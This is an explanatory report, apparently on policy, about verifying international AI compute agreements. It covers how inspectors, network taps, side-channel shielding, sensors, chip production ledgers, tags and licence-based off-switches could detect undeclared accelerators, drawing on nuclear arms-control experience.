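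Traffic from outside usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway in the data centre decrypts it. The device sits just behind that gateway, where it can normally read the traffic, and handles data in both directions:

- It overwrites the fields in each packet's header that a sender could use to hide a message.
- It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
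- It hashes the payload, which is the content of the packets without the headers, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

As in the commitment schemes already described, the prover keeps the content, and the verifier can later have any of it checked in a secure facility that repeats the declared computation. If the prover had sent out a file from the silent chips, none of its declared computations would have produced that file.

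Measuring traffic volume alone would not be enough. Under Cankaya and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 accelerators answering customers' questions would send out about 400 megabytes a second. A stolen 1-terabyte (TB) model would equal only 42 minutes of this traffic.

The two sides don't need a processor that both trust. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre without any electronics, gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier. The prover can then check that only correct hashes leave. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can use them to hide a message.

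Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. At the same rate, the 1,000-chip site would spend about €225,000. The components already exist, but Cankaya and colleagues had not built and tested the complete device when they published the design.

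The design explicitly assumes that physical monitoring forces all traffic through the device, and leaves open how to provide that monitoring. It also explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources, which are Baker and colleagues' subgoal 2.B. The taps would still make it harder for silent chips in the declared building to send results over the declared cables, but the warehouse has no taps.

Harack and colleagues describe two stricter boundaries. One is an air gap, which removes all network connections, so data can enter or leave only by physical delivery. The other uses keys from both parties to encrypt everything that leaves, so the prover cannot read the output until the verifier agrees. An air gap would not suit a site that serves customers over the internet. Both arrangements, like the taps, assume inspectors have already checked that the hardware inside has no other way to communicate.

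### Signals that bypass the taps

The prover owns the building and may have hidden equipment in it. Even computers with no network connection can leak data through physical effects such as radio emissions, sound and changes in power use. The verifier therefore has to limit every physical route that data could take out of the building, not just the network cables.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes four defences that reinforce one another. Inspectors look for hardware that has no legitimate purpose in a data centre. Metal enclosures, filters and physical breaks between components weaken any escaping signal. The verifier adds noise that the prover cannot predict and uses sensors to detect signals that should not be there.

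The effect of weakening a signal and adding noise follows from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal power divided by the noise power. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second (kbit/s), the verifier must keep *S*/*N* below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which means the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

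Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion over a wide range of frequencies. An enclosure around AI racks would weaken them less, because it needs openings for air, power and cables. This is why MIRI combines shielding with noise and sensors.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks, roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. This doesn't include guards or inspections. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build a prototype and have experts try to defeat it before relying on it.

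None of these defences reduces the leak to zero. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit is probably futile, and MIRI accepts a leak of a few kilobits a second because this makes the defences much cheaper.

### What a slow leak can carry

The time needed to leak a file is its size in bits divided by the rate of the leak. A 1 TB model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so leaking it would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years, at 1 kbit/s, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s). A perimeter that limits leaks to kilobits per second therefore protects against the loss of a very large model, but one that allows a megabit per second does not.

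A slow connection delays large models much longer than small files. MIRI calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to send at 5 kbit/s. A 1-gigabyte model would take 93 days at 1 kbit/s. At the same rate, a ten-kilobyte text file, enough for a few pages of findings, would take 80 seconds.

The claim about results therefore needs a numerical limit, such as "no silent chip can send out more than 1 kbit/s". How much protection that gives depends on what the prover wants. A leak that slow is nearly useless to a prover that wants to train a large model on the 64 chips and use it elsewhere, but it is ample for one that wants the chips to solve a research problem and send out the answer. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that secret work combined with a very slow signal remains a risk. They would address it with further checks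 on how the prover uses its chips, but somebody would have to find the silent chips before those checks could cover them.

Data can also leak through the monitored cables. Calculations on AI chips can vary slightly from run to run, so the secure facility has to accept small differences when it repeats them. A prover could use these differences to hide data in a model's answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 GPUs working at full speed, this adds up to about 40 Mbit/s, enough to send 1 TB in under three days.

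At the same rate per chip, the 1,000 declared chips could leak 200 kbit/s. If the silent chips could pass them a 70-gigabyte model, the declared chips could send it out in about a month. This estimate assumes the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the prover controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues suggest closing this leak by making calculations exactly repeatable, and note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has already published software that does this in a large model.

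A person can also carry data out. If one employee takes a 1 TB drive past the guards once a year, the average rate is about 250 kbit/s, far more than the few kilobits a second that MIRI would accept from physical signals. If the guards don't search people, even heavy spending on shielding leaves the larger route open.

### Enclosures from one server to a whole building

The boundary doesn't have to follow the walls of the building. Harack and colleagues compare enclosures of several sizes, and Baker and colleagues discuss sealing individual servers. For finding silent chips, these enclosures differ mainly in how much space they leave outside.

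| Enclosure | What it holds | Main advantage | Where a silent chip could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or server | One accelerator or a few | Works even if the chips inside have no trustworthy security features | In the next server |
| Pod | Dozens to hundreds of accelerators | Matches the group of chips that trains or runs a model | In the next rack |
| Shipping container | One or more pods | Can keep its location secret, for example for military use | Beside the container |
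| Data centre | Every accelerator on the site | Covers the space between racks | In another building |

Suppose the verifier seals all 1,000 declared chips in fourteen pods of up to 72 chips each. Even if every seal is intact and all data leaving the pods is recorded, the 64 silent chips could still be in an unsealed rack in the same room. A perimeter around the building would include that rack, but also more people, deliveries and hiding places.

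The verifier can put a perimeter around each pod and another around the building. Under Harack and colleagues' scheme of nested boundaries, data leaving a pod for the outside world would create a record at both perimeters, so a prover would have to defeat both to hide it. MIRI points out that smaller enclosures also limit how many chips can exchange data unmonitored, but cost more in total.

Repairs are a problem for a perimeter of any size, because each time a technician opens a rack, the prover has an opportunity to add or swap hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on figures Meta published on training Llama 3. At that rate, a pod of 72 GPUs would have a failure about once a month and the 1,000-chip site would have one about every two days, though not every failure requires opening a rack. Harack and colleagues suggest that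 an inspector attend the repairs that do, but leave open how much this would slow the operator down.

The conflict between secrecy and a search for silent chips is clearest in the case of the container. Inspectors from both sides would check its contents at a shared facility, and the prover would then move it to a secret location. The container would stay in contact with the verifier, and if contact failed for longer than an agreed time, the prover would have to bring it back for inspection. This could show that the chips inside were still the ones the inspectors saw. But a verifier that doesn't know where the container is can't search the ground around it, and the 64 silent chips could be in an identical container a few metres away. Harack and colleagues call the container idea highly speculative.

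### Choosing places at random

The opening inventory depends on people looking at hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could check everything at the example site, which has about 125 declared servers, but at a site with thousands they would probably have to check a random sample.

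Inspectors must sample physical locations, because a sample of enrolled chips can never include a non-participating one. They should number every rack position, including those the prover says are empty, and draw positions at random.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 rack positions, 50 of which hold undeclared servers. The chance that *n* checks find at least one of them is

1 − C(9,950, *n*) / C(10,000, *n*),

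where C(*a*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* positions out of *a*. With 300 checks the chance is about 78%, and about 580 checks raise it to 95%. MIRI uses the simpler formula familiar from the memory tests, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, with *p* as the undeclared fraction. That gives 598 checks for 95%, because it allows inspectors to pick the same position twice.

These numbers are encouraging only because 50 servers is a lot. If the 64 silent chips were in eight servers among the 10,000 positions, 300 checks would find at least one only about 22% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 3,120 checks. To have a 95% chance of finding a single undeclared server, inspectors would have to check 9,500 positions. Sampling can rule out a large hidden cluster with few checks, but ruling out a small one can require checking almost every position.

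The formulas also assume that inspectors always recognise an undeclared server when they look at it. If they missed half of them, perhaps because the accelerators were in cases that looked like ordinary storage servers, 300 checks would succeed only about 53% of the time. Opening the cases would help, but it interrupts the declared machines' work. MIRI suggests a quick outside check for most of the equipment, with X-rays or full disassembly for a few items. Disassembling ten racks could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars.

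Hardware must also stay in place during the inspection. At five minutes each, 580 checks would take one team about 48 hours. If the prover could move servers overnight, it could put undeclared ones in positions the inspectors had already checked. The perimeter must therefore be sealed before the count starts, and the inspectors must control movement between rooms as well as through the gates.

### Hidden rooms

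A room that the inspectors don't know about has no numbered positions, so they have no chance of selecting it, however many checks they make. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the site has 50 undeclared servers, which are equally likely to be in the ordinary racks or in a hidden room. After 580 clean checks, that probability falls to about 5.5%. Even if the inspectors checked all 10,000 numbered positions and found nothing, it would fall only to about 5.3%, because almost all the probability remaining after the first 580 checks is that the servers are in the hidden room.

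Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem through design information verification. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks a state's declared design for a facility, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure the building has no hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could check an AI data centre in the same way. If they see the foundations, walls and cable ducts before workers cover them, they can confirm that the numbered positions include every place where a server could go.

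Many data centres will have been built before states sign an agreement, with nobody monitoring construction for the verifier. Inspectors could compare the plans with measurements of the building and trace its power cables and cooling pipes. This would provide weaker evidence than monitoring construction, since the prover could have altered the plans and would know where to stop inspectors from drilling.

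The prover could also add a room later. To guard against a tunnel under the racks, MIRI suggests placing beneath each rack a sheet of tempered glass that would shatter if anybody drilled up through it. A design check covers the building only as it was on the day of the visit, so to keep the check valid, the guards have to record builders and their materials as carefully as they record servers.

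## What must trusted sensors guarantee before their readings can show absence?

Guards cannot watch every rack all day, so a sealed perimeter depends on cameras, seals and other instruments. The verifier could require each instrument to hold a secret key, as an attested chip does, and to sign every reading with it. The signature would show which instrument produced the reading and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the reading was true.

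Suppose a camera in the declared building signs a picture of a storeroom every minute. The 64 silent chips are in the storeroom, but the pictures show bare shelves because the prover has turned the camera to face a different room or hung a large photograph in front of the lens. The camera's key is still safe, its software is unmodified, and every signature is valid.

A reading is authentic if the expected sensor produced it, and true if it correctly describes the place the verifier wants to know about. Cryptography can establish authenticity, but truth also depends on where the sensor is, what it faces and what stands between it and that place. A motion detector in a camera might reveal that somebody had turned the camera. But it would not react to a photograph placed in front of the lens, and it is another sensor the verifier has to trust.

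### Six requirements

Sensors have to meet six requirements before their readings can count as evidence that a site has no silent chips.

| Requirement | How the 64 chips could escape if it fails |
|---|---|
| Coverage of every place a chip could be | They are in a room without a sensor, or in the warehouse |
| A signal that a working chip cannot avoid giving off | The sensor measures network traffic, and the chips are not on the network |
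| Known sensitivity | The sensor cannot detect fewer than 100 chips, and nobody has tested it to find out |
| Fresh readings | The prover sends readings that it saved before the chips arrived |
| Evidence of tampering | The prover adjusts the sensor to read 6% low and leaves no trace |
| Acceptance by both sides | The prover fears espionage and refuses the sensor, so nothing measures that hall |

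A nonce only partly solves the problem of freshness. If the camera signs a new random number with each picture, the signature must be recent, but the prover could still be playing an old recording in front of the lens. The verifier can make this harder by changing the scene, for example by switching on a lamp in the storeroom at random moments and checking that the pictures brighten. The prover would then have to copy every change into the false scene immediately.

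Nuclear test monitoring is the best example of sensors that have wide coverage and detect an unavoidable signal. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes an international network of about 300 stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion, so analysts can locate it. The signal travels far enough that the stations can cover places no inspector has visited.

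A working accelerator gives off no signal of that kind. At 700 watts each, the 64 chips would produce about 45 kilowatts of heat, which an observer outside the warehouse could easily mistake for heat from a bakery or a laundry. Sensors therefore have to be close to the chips, and somebody has to decide where to put each sensor.

Poor coverage has caused serious failures in nuclear verification. Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Accurate measurements at the declared facilities did not help inspectors find the others. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. The stronger system has had no known major failure, and the programmes that the older one missed all ended or were discovered before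 they produced a weapon.

The task is easier inside a known building. A working chip must draw current, so Baker and colleagues propose using power meters there to check that the site's reported computing adds up to the expected total.

### How small an excess a sensor can detect

Suppose a sensor gives a reading proportional to the number of working accelerators in the building, with a standard error of 0.5%. At an honest site with 1,000 chips, the standard error is 5 chips, so about two-thirds of the readings would fall between 995 and 1,005.

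The verifier has to choose a level at which to raise the alarm. If it accepts false alarms 5% of the time, it should set the level 1.645 standard errors above 1,000, at about 1,008. If it also wants to miss a cheating site no more than 5% of the time, that site's average reading must be a further 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level. The smallest excess that the sensor can reliably detect is therefore

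(1.645 + 1.645) × 5 = 3.29 × 5 ≈ 16 chips.

The 64 silent chips would set off the alarm practically every time. Ten silent chips would set it off only about 64% of the time, so the sensor would not meet the verifier's standard for detecting them. A single silent chip would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 7%.

A reading can thus support the claim that no more than *k* chips are hidden, but not that none are. If the sensor reads 1,000, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1,008 chips are working in the building. An agreement that relies on sensors must specify how many hidden chips the parties will tolerate.

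Averaging many readings reduces *k* only if their errors are independent. About 270 independent readings would bring the smallest detectable excess down to one chip. But a calibration error that made the sensor read 0.5% too low would leave every reading five chips short, and averaging would not correct it. Averaging would also miss any chip that was switched off while the readings were taken.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. With one check a day, a 5% false alarm rate means about 18 false alarms a year at an honest site. The verifier could reduce this to about one a year by raising the alarm level, but the smallest detectable excess would then rise to 22 chips.

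The same percentage error hides more chips at a larger site. With 100,000 declared chips, the standard error is 500 chips and the smallest detectable excess is about 1,645. The 64 silent chips would be fewer than the smallest detectable excess at any site with more than about 3,900 declared chips. Measuring each hall separately would reduce the smallest detectable total excess to about 164 chips if the site had 100 halls of 1,000 chips, each with its own sensor and independent errors.

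All these figures assume that the prover does not manipulate the signal. If the reading depends on how hard each chip works, the prover can run the 64 silent chips at full speed and bring the total back to 1,000 by running the declared chips 6.4% below their usual level. To detect this, the verifier would again need a good estimate of how efficiently the declared chips can run each job.

### A field test in Switzerland

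In March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) organised a one-day experiment to test how well inspectors and instruments could confirm that nuclear weapons were absent. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes the results. At a former Swiss air-defence base with 32 hardened bunkers, participants acted out an inspection under an imaginary treaty. The treaty required states to move nuclear weapons away from bases where they could be loaded quickly onto aircraft or missiles, and the inspectors had to confirm that one such base held none.

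The organisers chose this kind of treaty partly because it makes verification easier. States keep nuclear weapons in special guarded facilities whose locations other states usually know, so inspectors need to visit only a few sites. Podvig contrasts this with confirming that a whole country has no nuclear weapons, which would open almost any facility to inspection. Searching for silent chips is closer to the second task, because accelerators can run in any building with enough power and cooling.

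The hosts gave the inspectors a diagram of the base that labelled each building as either a possible weapons store or an "auxiliary" building. Two teams walked round the site to check the diagram and found several structures it left out, including a bunker that looked identical to the declared weapons stores. The hosts, following their script, refused to open it, so the inspectors photographed and measured its doors and recorded a formal challenge. They also challenged the "auxiliary" label on a bunker that resembled a weapons store.

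Podvig concludes that inspectors should have the right to enter every building inside the perimeter instead of relying on the host's labels. Satellite images had already revealed several of the missing structures before the visit, which suggests that they can help check a list of buildings. However, images of a data centre's roof would not show which racks held undeclared chips.

Satellites were less useful for checking that nobody emptied the base before the inspectors arrived. The hosts had at least 24 hours' notice. UNIDIR's partners approached six commercial satellite companies, and two could take suitable pictures in time. They took four images in the last 44 hours, three of them within half an hour of one another. Podvig argues that the risk of being photographed could still deter cheating, since removing nuclear weapons takes several vehicles and a large security escort. A photograph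 would be less likely to reveal the removal of the 64 chips, because their eight servers would fit in one van.

### A false alarm from an empty box

The inspectors used radiation detectors on some of the containers in the bunkers. They first measured the background neutron level, then the level beside the container, and recorded an anomaly if the second count exceeded the background by more than four standard deviations (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023, *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*).

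The organisers put a neutron source in one container to test the procedure. The detector counted 4,485 neutrons there in 150 seconds, far above the alarm level of 28. At an empty container in the bunker next door, the detector counted 45, which was also enough for an alarm. After the organisers removed all the sources, the count in that bunker fell to 1.5.

The detector had worked correctly both times. The second bunker did have extra neutrons, but Lepowsky and colleagues concluded that they came through the wall from the source next door. The inspectors missed this because they could not move the container and so had measured the background outdoors. The container was empty, but the inspectors wrote in their official report that the anomaly prevented them from confirming the absence of weapons at the base.

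A second instrument, which measured gamma rays, nearly caused another false alarm. The inspectors pointed the detector at a wall for the background reading and towards the doors for the measurement. The second count was about 7% higher, with 130 extra counts against an alarm level of 146. The container was again empty, and the change in direction most likely explains the difference.

For Podvig, the most important lesson of the experiment was the need for a reliable baseline. Lepowsky and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could distort the baseline by hiding a radiation source nearby during the background measurement and then removing it, so that a container with plutonium would later seem normal.

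The same deception would work at the data centre. Suppose the verifier calibrates its sensor by measuring the building when it believes exactly 1,000 chips are running. If the 64 silent chips are running too, the sensor will report 1,064 chips as 1,000 from then on. Its readings will be authentic, fresh and precise, but all 6% too low. Calibration therefore depends on the same physical inventory that the perimeter depends on.

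Simple methods did surprisingly well in the experiment. An inspector partly lifted the pallet under one container and judged that it weighed less than 100 kilograms, which suggested it held no warhead. Others tapped on containers and heard that they were hollow. But Lepowsky and colleagues warn that a state might store weapons in pieces, so inspectors may have to examine quite small containers. An accelerator is smaller and lighter than a warhead, and a server full of them looks much like any other server.

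The host's behaviour during inspections is also evidence. Podvig writes that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that refusal to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of one. On this view, a host's refusal to open a bunker may be more informative than a neutron count. A data centre's verifier could also learn from a refusal, but only about a place it knew to ask about.

### Instruments that both sides trust

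Podvig notes that inspectors in the Swiss experiment skipped the steps for checking and authenticating their detection equipment, because others had already tested those steps extensively. Between hostile states, checking and authenticating the equipment would be one of the hardest parts of an agreement. The verifier worries that the instrument will give false readings, and the prover worries that it will reveal secrets. If either side builds the instrument alone, the other has reason to suspect it.

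Arms-control researchers have tried to satisfy both sides with an "information barrier", a device that takes a sensitive measurement but displays only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make an inspection system much more complex, which makes it difficult for both sides to check. After about three decades of work, rival states still have no accepted way to prove that a complex electronic device is free of hidden flaws.

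Withholding data also makes mistakes harder to understand. The gamma detector at the Swiss base saved no measurements, and security rules prevented the team from taking its detailed data away. Lepowsky and colleagues later had to make a similar measurement in a laboratory to see what the data had probably looked like.

Random selection can make sabotage risky. Suppose the prover supplies ten identical sensors, and the verifier picks one at random to install and takes five of the others apart. If the prover has rigged one sensor, the verifier has a 10% chance of installing it and a 50% chance of taking it apart. Rigging more sensors makes discovery more likely. But this works only if taking a sensor apart would expose the flaw, which is plausible for a simple instrument but doubtful for a modern chip.

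Alternatively, each side can install its own sensor in the same place. The verifier can then rely on its own readings, and the prover can monitor what leaves the verifier's device, as in the schemes for tapping network cables. Baker and colleagues note that suitable sensors still have to be designed and manufactured. A second sensor also doesn't protect against a faked scene, since both sensors would show an empty storeroom if they were facing a photograph of one.

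Different kinds of evidence expose a false scene better than several sensors of the same kind. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares a state's reports with the findings of IAEA inspectors and with other information, such as news reports and tips from other states. A prover that fakes one camera's view would also have to make the deliveries, repair records and staff accounts agree with it.

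### Comparing two objects without learning about either

Physical zero-knowledge needs no information barrier, because the instrument never records the secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston developed the idea for inspecting warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The host presents an object for dismantling and claims that it is a genuine warhead. The inspector wants to check that it matches a reference warhead, but must not learn how either is built.

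A beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves bubbles in an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the bubbles would normally form a picture of the inside. Let *n* be the number of bubbles that a genuine warhead would produce in a particular detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads that detector with *N* − *n* bubbles, where *N* is the same for every detector. After the exposure, the total is

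(*N* − *n*) + *n* = *N*.

Every detector shows *N*, apart from random variation, so the inspector sees a flat image and learns nothing about the design. *ZKPs* (2020) compares the process to adding a positive photograph to its negative, which leaves an even grey. If the object is a fake that would produce *n*′ bubbles, the total is *N* + (*n*′ − *n*), and the differences appear in the image.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake, so it must prepare two arrays in advance. The inspector then randomly chooses which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test object. If one array suits the genuine warhead and the other suits the fake, the host has a 50% chance that the inspector pairs them in its favour. After five rounds with new arrays, its chance of passing every time is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) therefore put the inspector's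 confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

The detectors contain no electronics, which makes them easier for both sides to trust. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key aspects of the protocol. It also suggests using physical zero-knowledge for other confidential comparisons, such as matching DNA in criminal cases. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) adapted definitions from cryptography to inspections of real warheads. They note that Fisch, Freund and Naor also followed up the original proposal.

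The comparison can show that two objects match, but the inspector still needs a reason to believe that the reference warhead is real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) states that the value of every such measurement depends on this. If the host supplied a fake as the reference, identical fakes would pass every round. In the scheme in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the two sides pick a weapon at random and accept it as genuine based on where they found it rather than on a neutron measurement.

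The 2017 paper also sets out three conditions for an ideal protocol: it should pass every real warhead, raise an alarm for every fake, and reveal nothing else. All three concern objects that the host brings to the test, so a protocol can meet them even if the host keeps a warhead in a cave.

A similar comparison might work for sealed cabinets in a data centre. Suppose inspectors have opened one storage cabinet and found no accelerators. They could then check that 200 others match it without learning how the prover builds its storage. This might reveal a cabinet with accelerators inside if the measurement were sensitive enough to detect them, but it would cover only the 201 cabinets that the prover presented. As with ordinary zero-knowledge proofs, somebody else has to check that the prover hasn't left anything out.

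### Proving a physical fact over a network

"Virtual proofs of reality" do not need a trusted sensor at the prover's site. The verifier makes a witness object, whose responses to challenges depend on a physical condition such as its temperature. The verifier records the responses under various conditions, then gives the object to the prover. Later, the verifier sends a challenge over the network, and the prover returns the object's response. If the response matches the record for 20 °C, the verifier concludes that the object is at 20 °C.

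The object's security comes from a structure so irregular that nobody can copy it or predict its responses. It needs no secret key or tamper-proof casing. The verifier does not have to trust any of the prover's electronics, but it relies on copying and prediction being infeasible.

Suppose the verifier wants to know whether silent chips are heating a storeroom, and asks the prover to keep a witness object there. The object's responses show that it is at 20 °C. The responses would be the same if the storeroom were at 35 °C and the prover had put the object in a cool box or another room. A second witness object could prove the distance between the two, but the prover could move both. Before the verifier can use the object's temperature as evidence about the storeroom, an inspector has to fix the object in place, check that air from the chips reaches it, and seal it so that any later interference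 leaves a trace.

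## Can control of chip production and supply replace searching for hidden chips?

Perimeters and sensors cover particular places, and the 64 silent chips could be somewhere the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier could instead start from the few factories that can make the most advanced accelerators. If it knew how many chips they had made, it could subtract the ones it could account for, and any hidden chips would be among the rest.

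Control of chip production and supply is the strongest alternative to a search because it gives an upper bound on the number of chips across all sites, declared or undeclared. It can replace a search only if the production count is complete and the number of chips unaccounted for is too small to matter.

### A ledger of 100,000 chips

Suppose the factories have made 100,000 accelerators. Of these, 96,500 pass attestation, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of another 1,200. If *P* is the number produced, *A* the number that attest and *D* the number destroyed, the number unaccounted for is

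*U* = *P* − *A* − *D* = 100,000 − 96,500 − 1,200 = 2,300.

At most 2,300 chips from these factories can be silent, wherever they are and whoever owns them. Most of them probably have ordinary explanations, such as being in transit, stored as spares, or thrown away after breaking without anyone recording it. But the ledger gives only a total, and 2,300 chips is enough for about 36 hidden groups of 64.

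Attestation is much more useful as one input to this calculation than it is alone. But the upper bound still depends on *P*, and the verifier cannot confirm from chips' signatures how many chips a factory made. If the production figure could be wrong by 1%, or 1,000 chips, in either direction, the true remainder could be anywhere from 1,300 to 3,300. To notice 64 missing chips, the verifier would need a combined error below 0.064% of production and would also have to explain the other 2,236 chips in the remainder.

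Real production is much larger. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. A 1% error in that figure would be almost 40,000 chips.

Deliberate omission is worse than miscounting, because a missing chip creates a discrepancy only if someone recorded it in the first place. If the factories made 101,000 chips and recorded 100,000, the ledger would still show 2,300 unaccounted for, when the true number was 3,300.

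A ledger, like the sales records considered earlier, gives a cheating prover a reason to make one chip answer under two identities. The prover could also obtain false destruction certificates for 64 working chips, so someone has to match each scrapped chip to its identifier and watch it being crushed.

### Counting at the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from production onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could plausibly cover them all. They would use inventory audits, cameras and staff interviews to check that each plant had the capacity it claimed and was not secretly making or distributing chips. The chips go through further steps before they reach a data centre, so each company along the way would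 also have to document what it received, stored and passed on.

Counting finished chips is not enough, because the factory reports how many chips fail testing and could overstate the number. For example, a factory that processes 2,500 silicon wafers, each with room for 50 chips, has 125,000 candidates. If 80% work, it has 100,000 good chips and 25,000 rejects. By reporting that only 79% worked, it could keep 1,250 good chips out of the records. Inspectors can make this harder by counting the rejects, since the factory would then have to show them 26,250 rejects. They would also need to test a sample of the rejects, because the factory could hide working chips among them.

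A factory outside the scheme is harder to deal with. If it made the 64 chips, they were never included in *P*, so subtraction cannot reveal them. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably prevent secret production for years by also tracking critical equipment, especially the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print very fine patterns on silicon. They say this depends on nobody finding another way to make advanced chips, and they worry that highly capable AI systems might help someone do this.

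*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chip manufacturing is now concentrated enough for hardware controls to work, but that the time left to use them is shrinking. A ledger based only on NVIDIA's suppliers is already incomplete, because Huawei also makes accelerators. An agreement between the United States and China would need to cover the factories on both sides.

The parties also have to define which chips count as accelerators. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in US export controls, which is based on a chip's performance and whether its maker markets it for data centres. They warn that consumer gaming chips could become useful if developers learned to pool them. MIRI's *Summary* of their research notes a growing market for chips specialised for running trained models, which a determined state might also be able to use for training. If the definition leaves out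 a type of chip that can do the forbidden work, the ledger can balance while the prover owns thousands of those chips.

### Following each chip after it leaves

The verifier can use the production figure to calculate the most chips that could be missing worldwide, but not to find out who has them. Finding that out requires a chain of custody, which is a checked record of where each chip has been and who has held it, from factory to destruction.

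In the simplest version of Scher and Thiergart's scheme, data-centre operators register the chips they own and where they keep them. When a chip changes hands, the parties update the register. Inspectors visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips, while cameras and controls at the gates make it hard to move chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up such a register in under a year.

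Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and ownership of random samples of chips throughout their lives, using inspections, perhaps cameras, and identifiers that are hard to fake. The verifier has to draw these samples from the factory's production records, not from the prover's declaration, which would omit a diverted chip. The verifier can then select that chip and ask its last recorded owner to produce it. If 2,300 of the 100,000 chips had disappeared, about 130 random checks would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of them. If only 64 had disappeared, the same chance would require about 4,600 checks.

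Baker and colleagues suggest that users with few chips could be exempt. This would spare universities and small firms a lot of paperwork, but a prover could exploit the exemption. If it covered anyone with fewer than 16 chips, the prover could buy the 64 chips through five front companies. The verifier would need financial investigators to look for buyers with common owners.

Older chips are a bigger gap. According to Scher and Thiergart, millions of AI chips already exist, and as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. New laws, intelligence work and records from the few companies that make the chips could help states find many of them. But the first entry in the ledger would still be partly an estimate, and any error in it would carry into every later total, as it does when inspectors miscount the chips inside a perimeter.

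Scher and Thiergart suggest that companies and individuals could keep ownership of their chips but house them in a small number of monitored facilities, much as cloud customers already use machines in someone else's building. Concentrating chips this way would make the legitimate ones easier to check and leave fewer innocent explanations for a chip found elsewhere.

### Tags and the one chip too many

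Arms-control specialists have a way to make a numerical limit easier to enforce. Under a plain limit of 1,000 accelerators, an inspector who finds a chip in a warehouse can't tell whether it is the 900th or the 1,001st without counting all the others at the same time.

Suppose the parties issue exactly 1,000 tags, which nobody can copy or transfer undetected, and agree that every accelerator must have one. This turns the limit into a ban on untagged accelerators, so an inspector who finds one untagged accelerator can prove a violation without counting the rest.

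For chips with secure keys, the tag could be an entry on the verifier's list of 1,000 identities. A valid key alone would not be enough, since the 64 hidden H100s have valid keys too. Chips without keys would need a physical tag, such as a seal with a pattern that is very hard to reproduce.

A "buddy tag" is a separate token that the owner keeps near each item rather than attaching to it, so that inspectors don't have to touch sensitive equipment. When inspectors choose a site at short notice, the owner must show as many tokens as there are items. A motion sensor in each token reveals whether the owner has just brought it from another site. This could suit a data centre whose operator didn't want inspectors handling its servers, but it works only at sites that inspectors visit.

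Tags make chance discoveries much more useful. A customs officer, repair technician or fire crew could come across an untagged server, which would be enough to reveal a violation. If a secret site had a 2% chance of discovery each year, independently of other years, the chance over ten years would be about 18%. That might deter some provers, but somebody would still have to find the chips, because a missing tag doesn't stop a chip from working.

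### Chips that stop without a licence

A chip could also be built to work only with regularly renewed permission. The verifier would then care less whether silent chips exist, because a chip that never contacted anyone would not run.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread throughout the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a nonce and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops its part of the chip.

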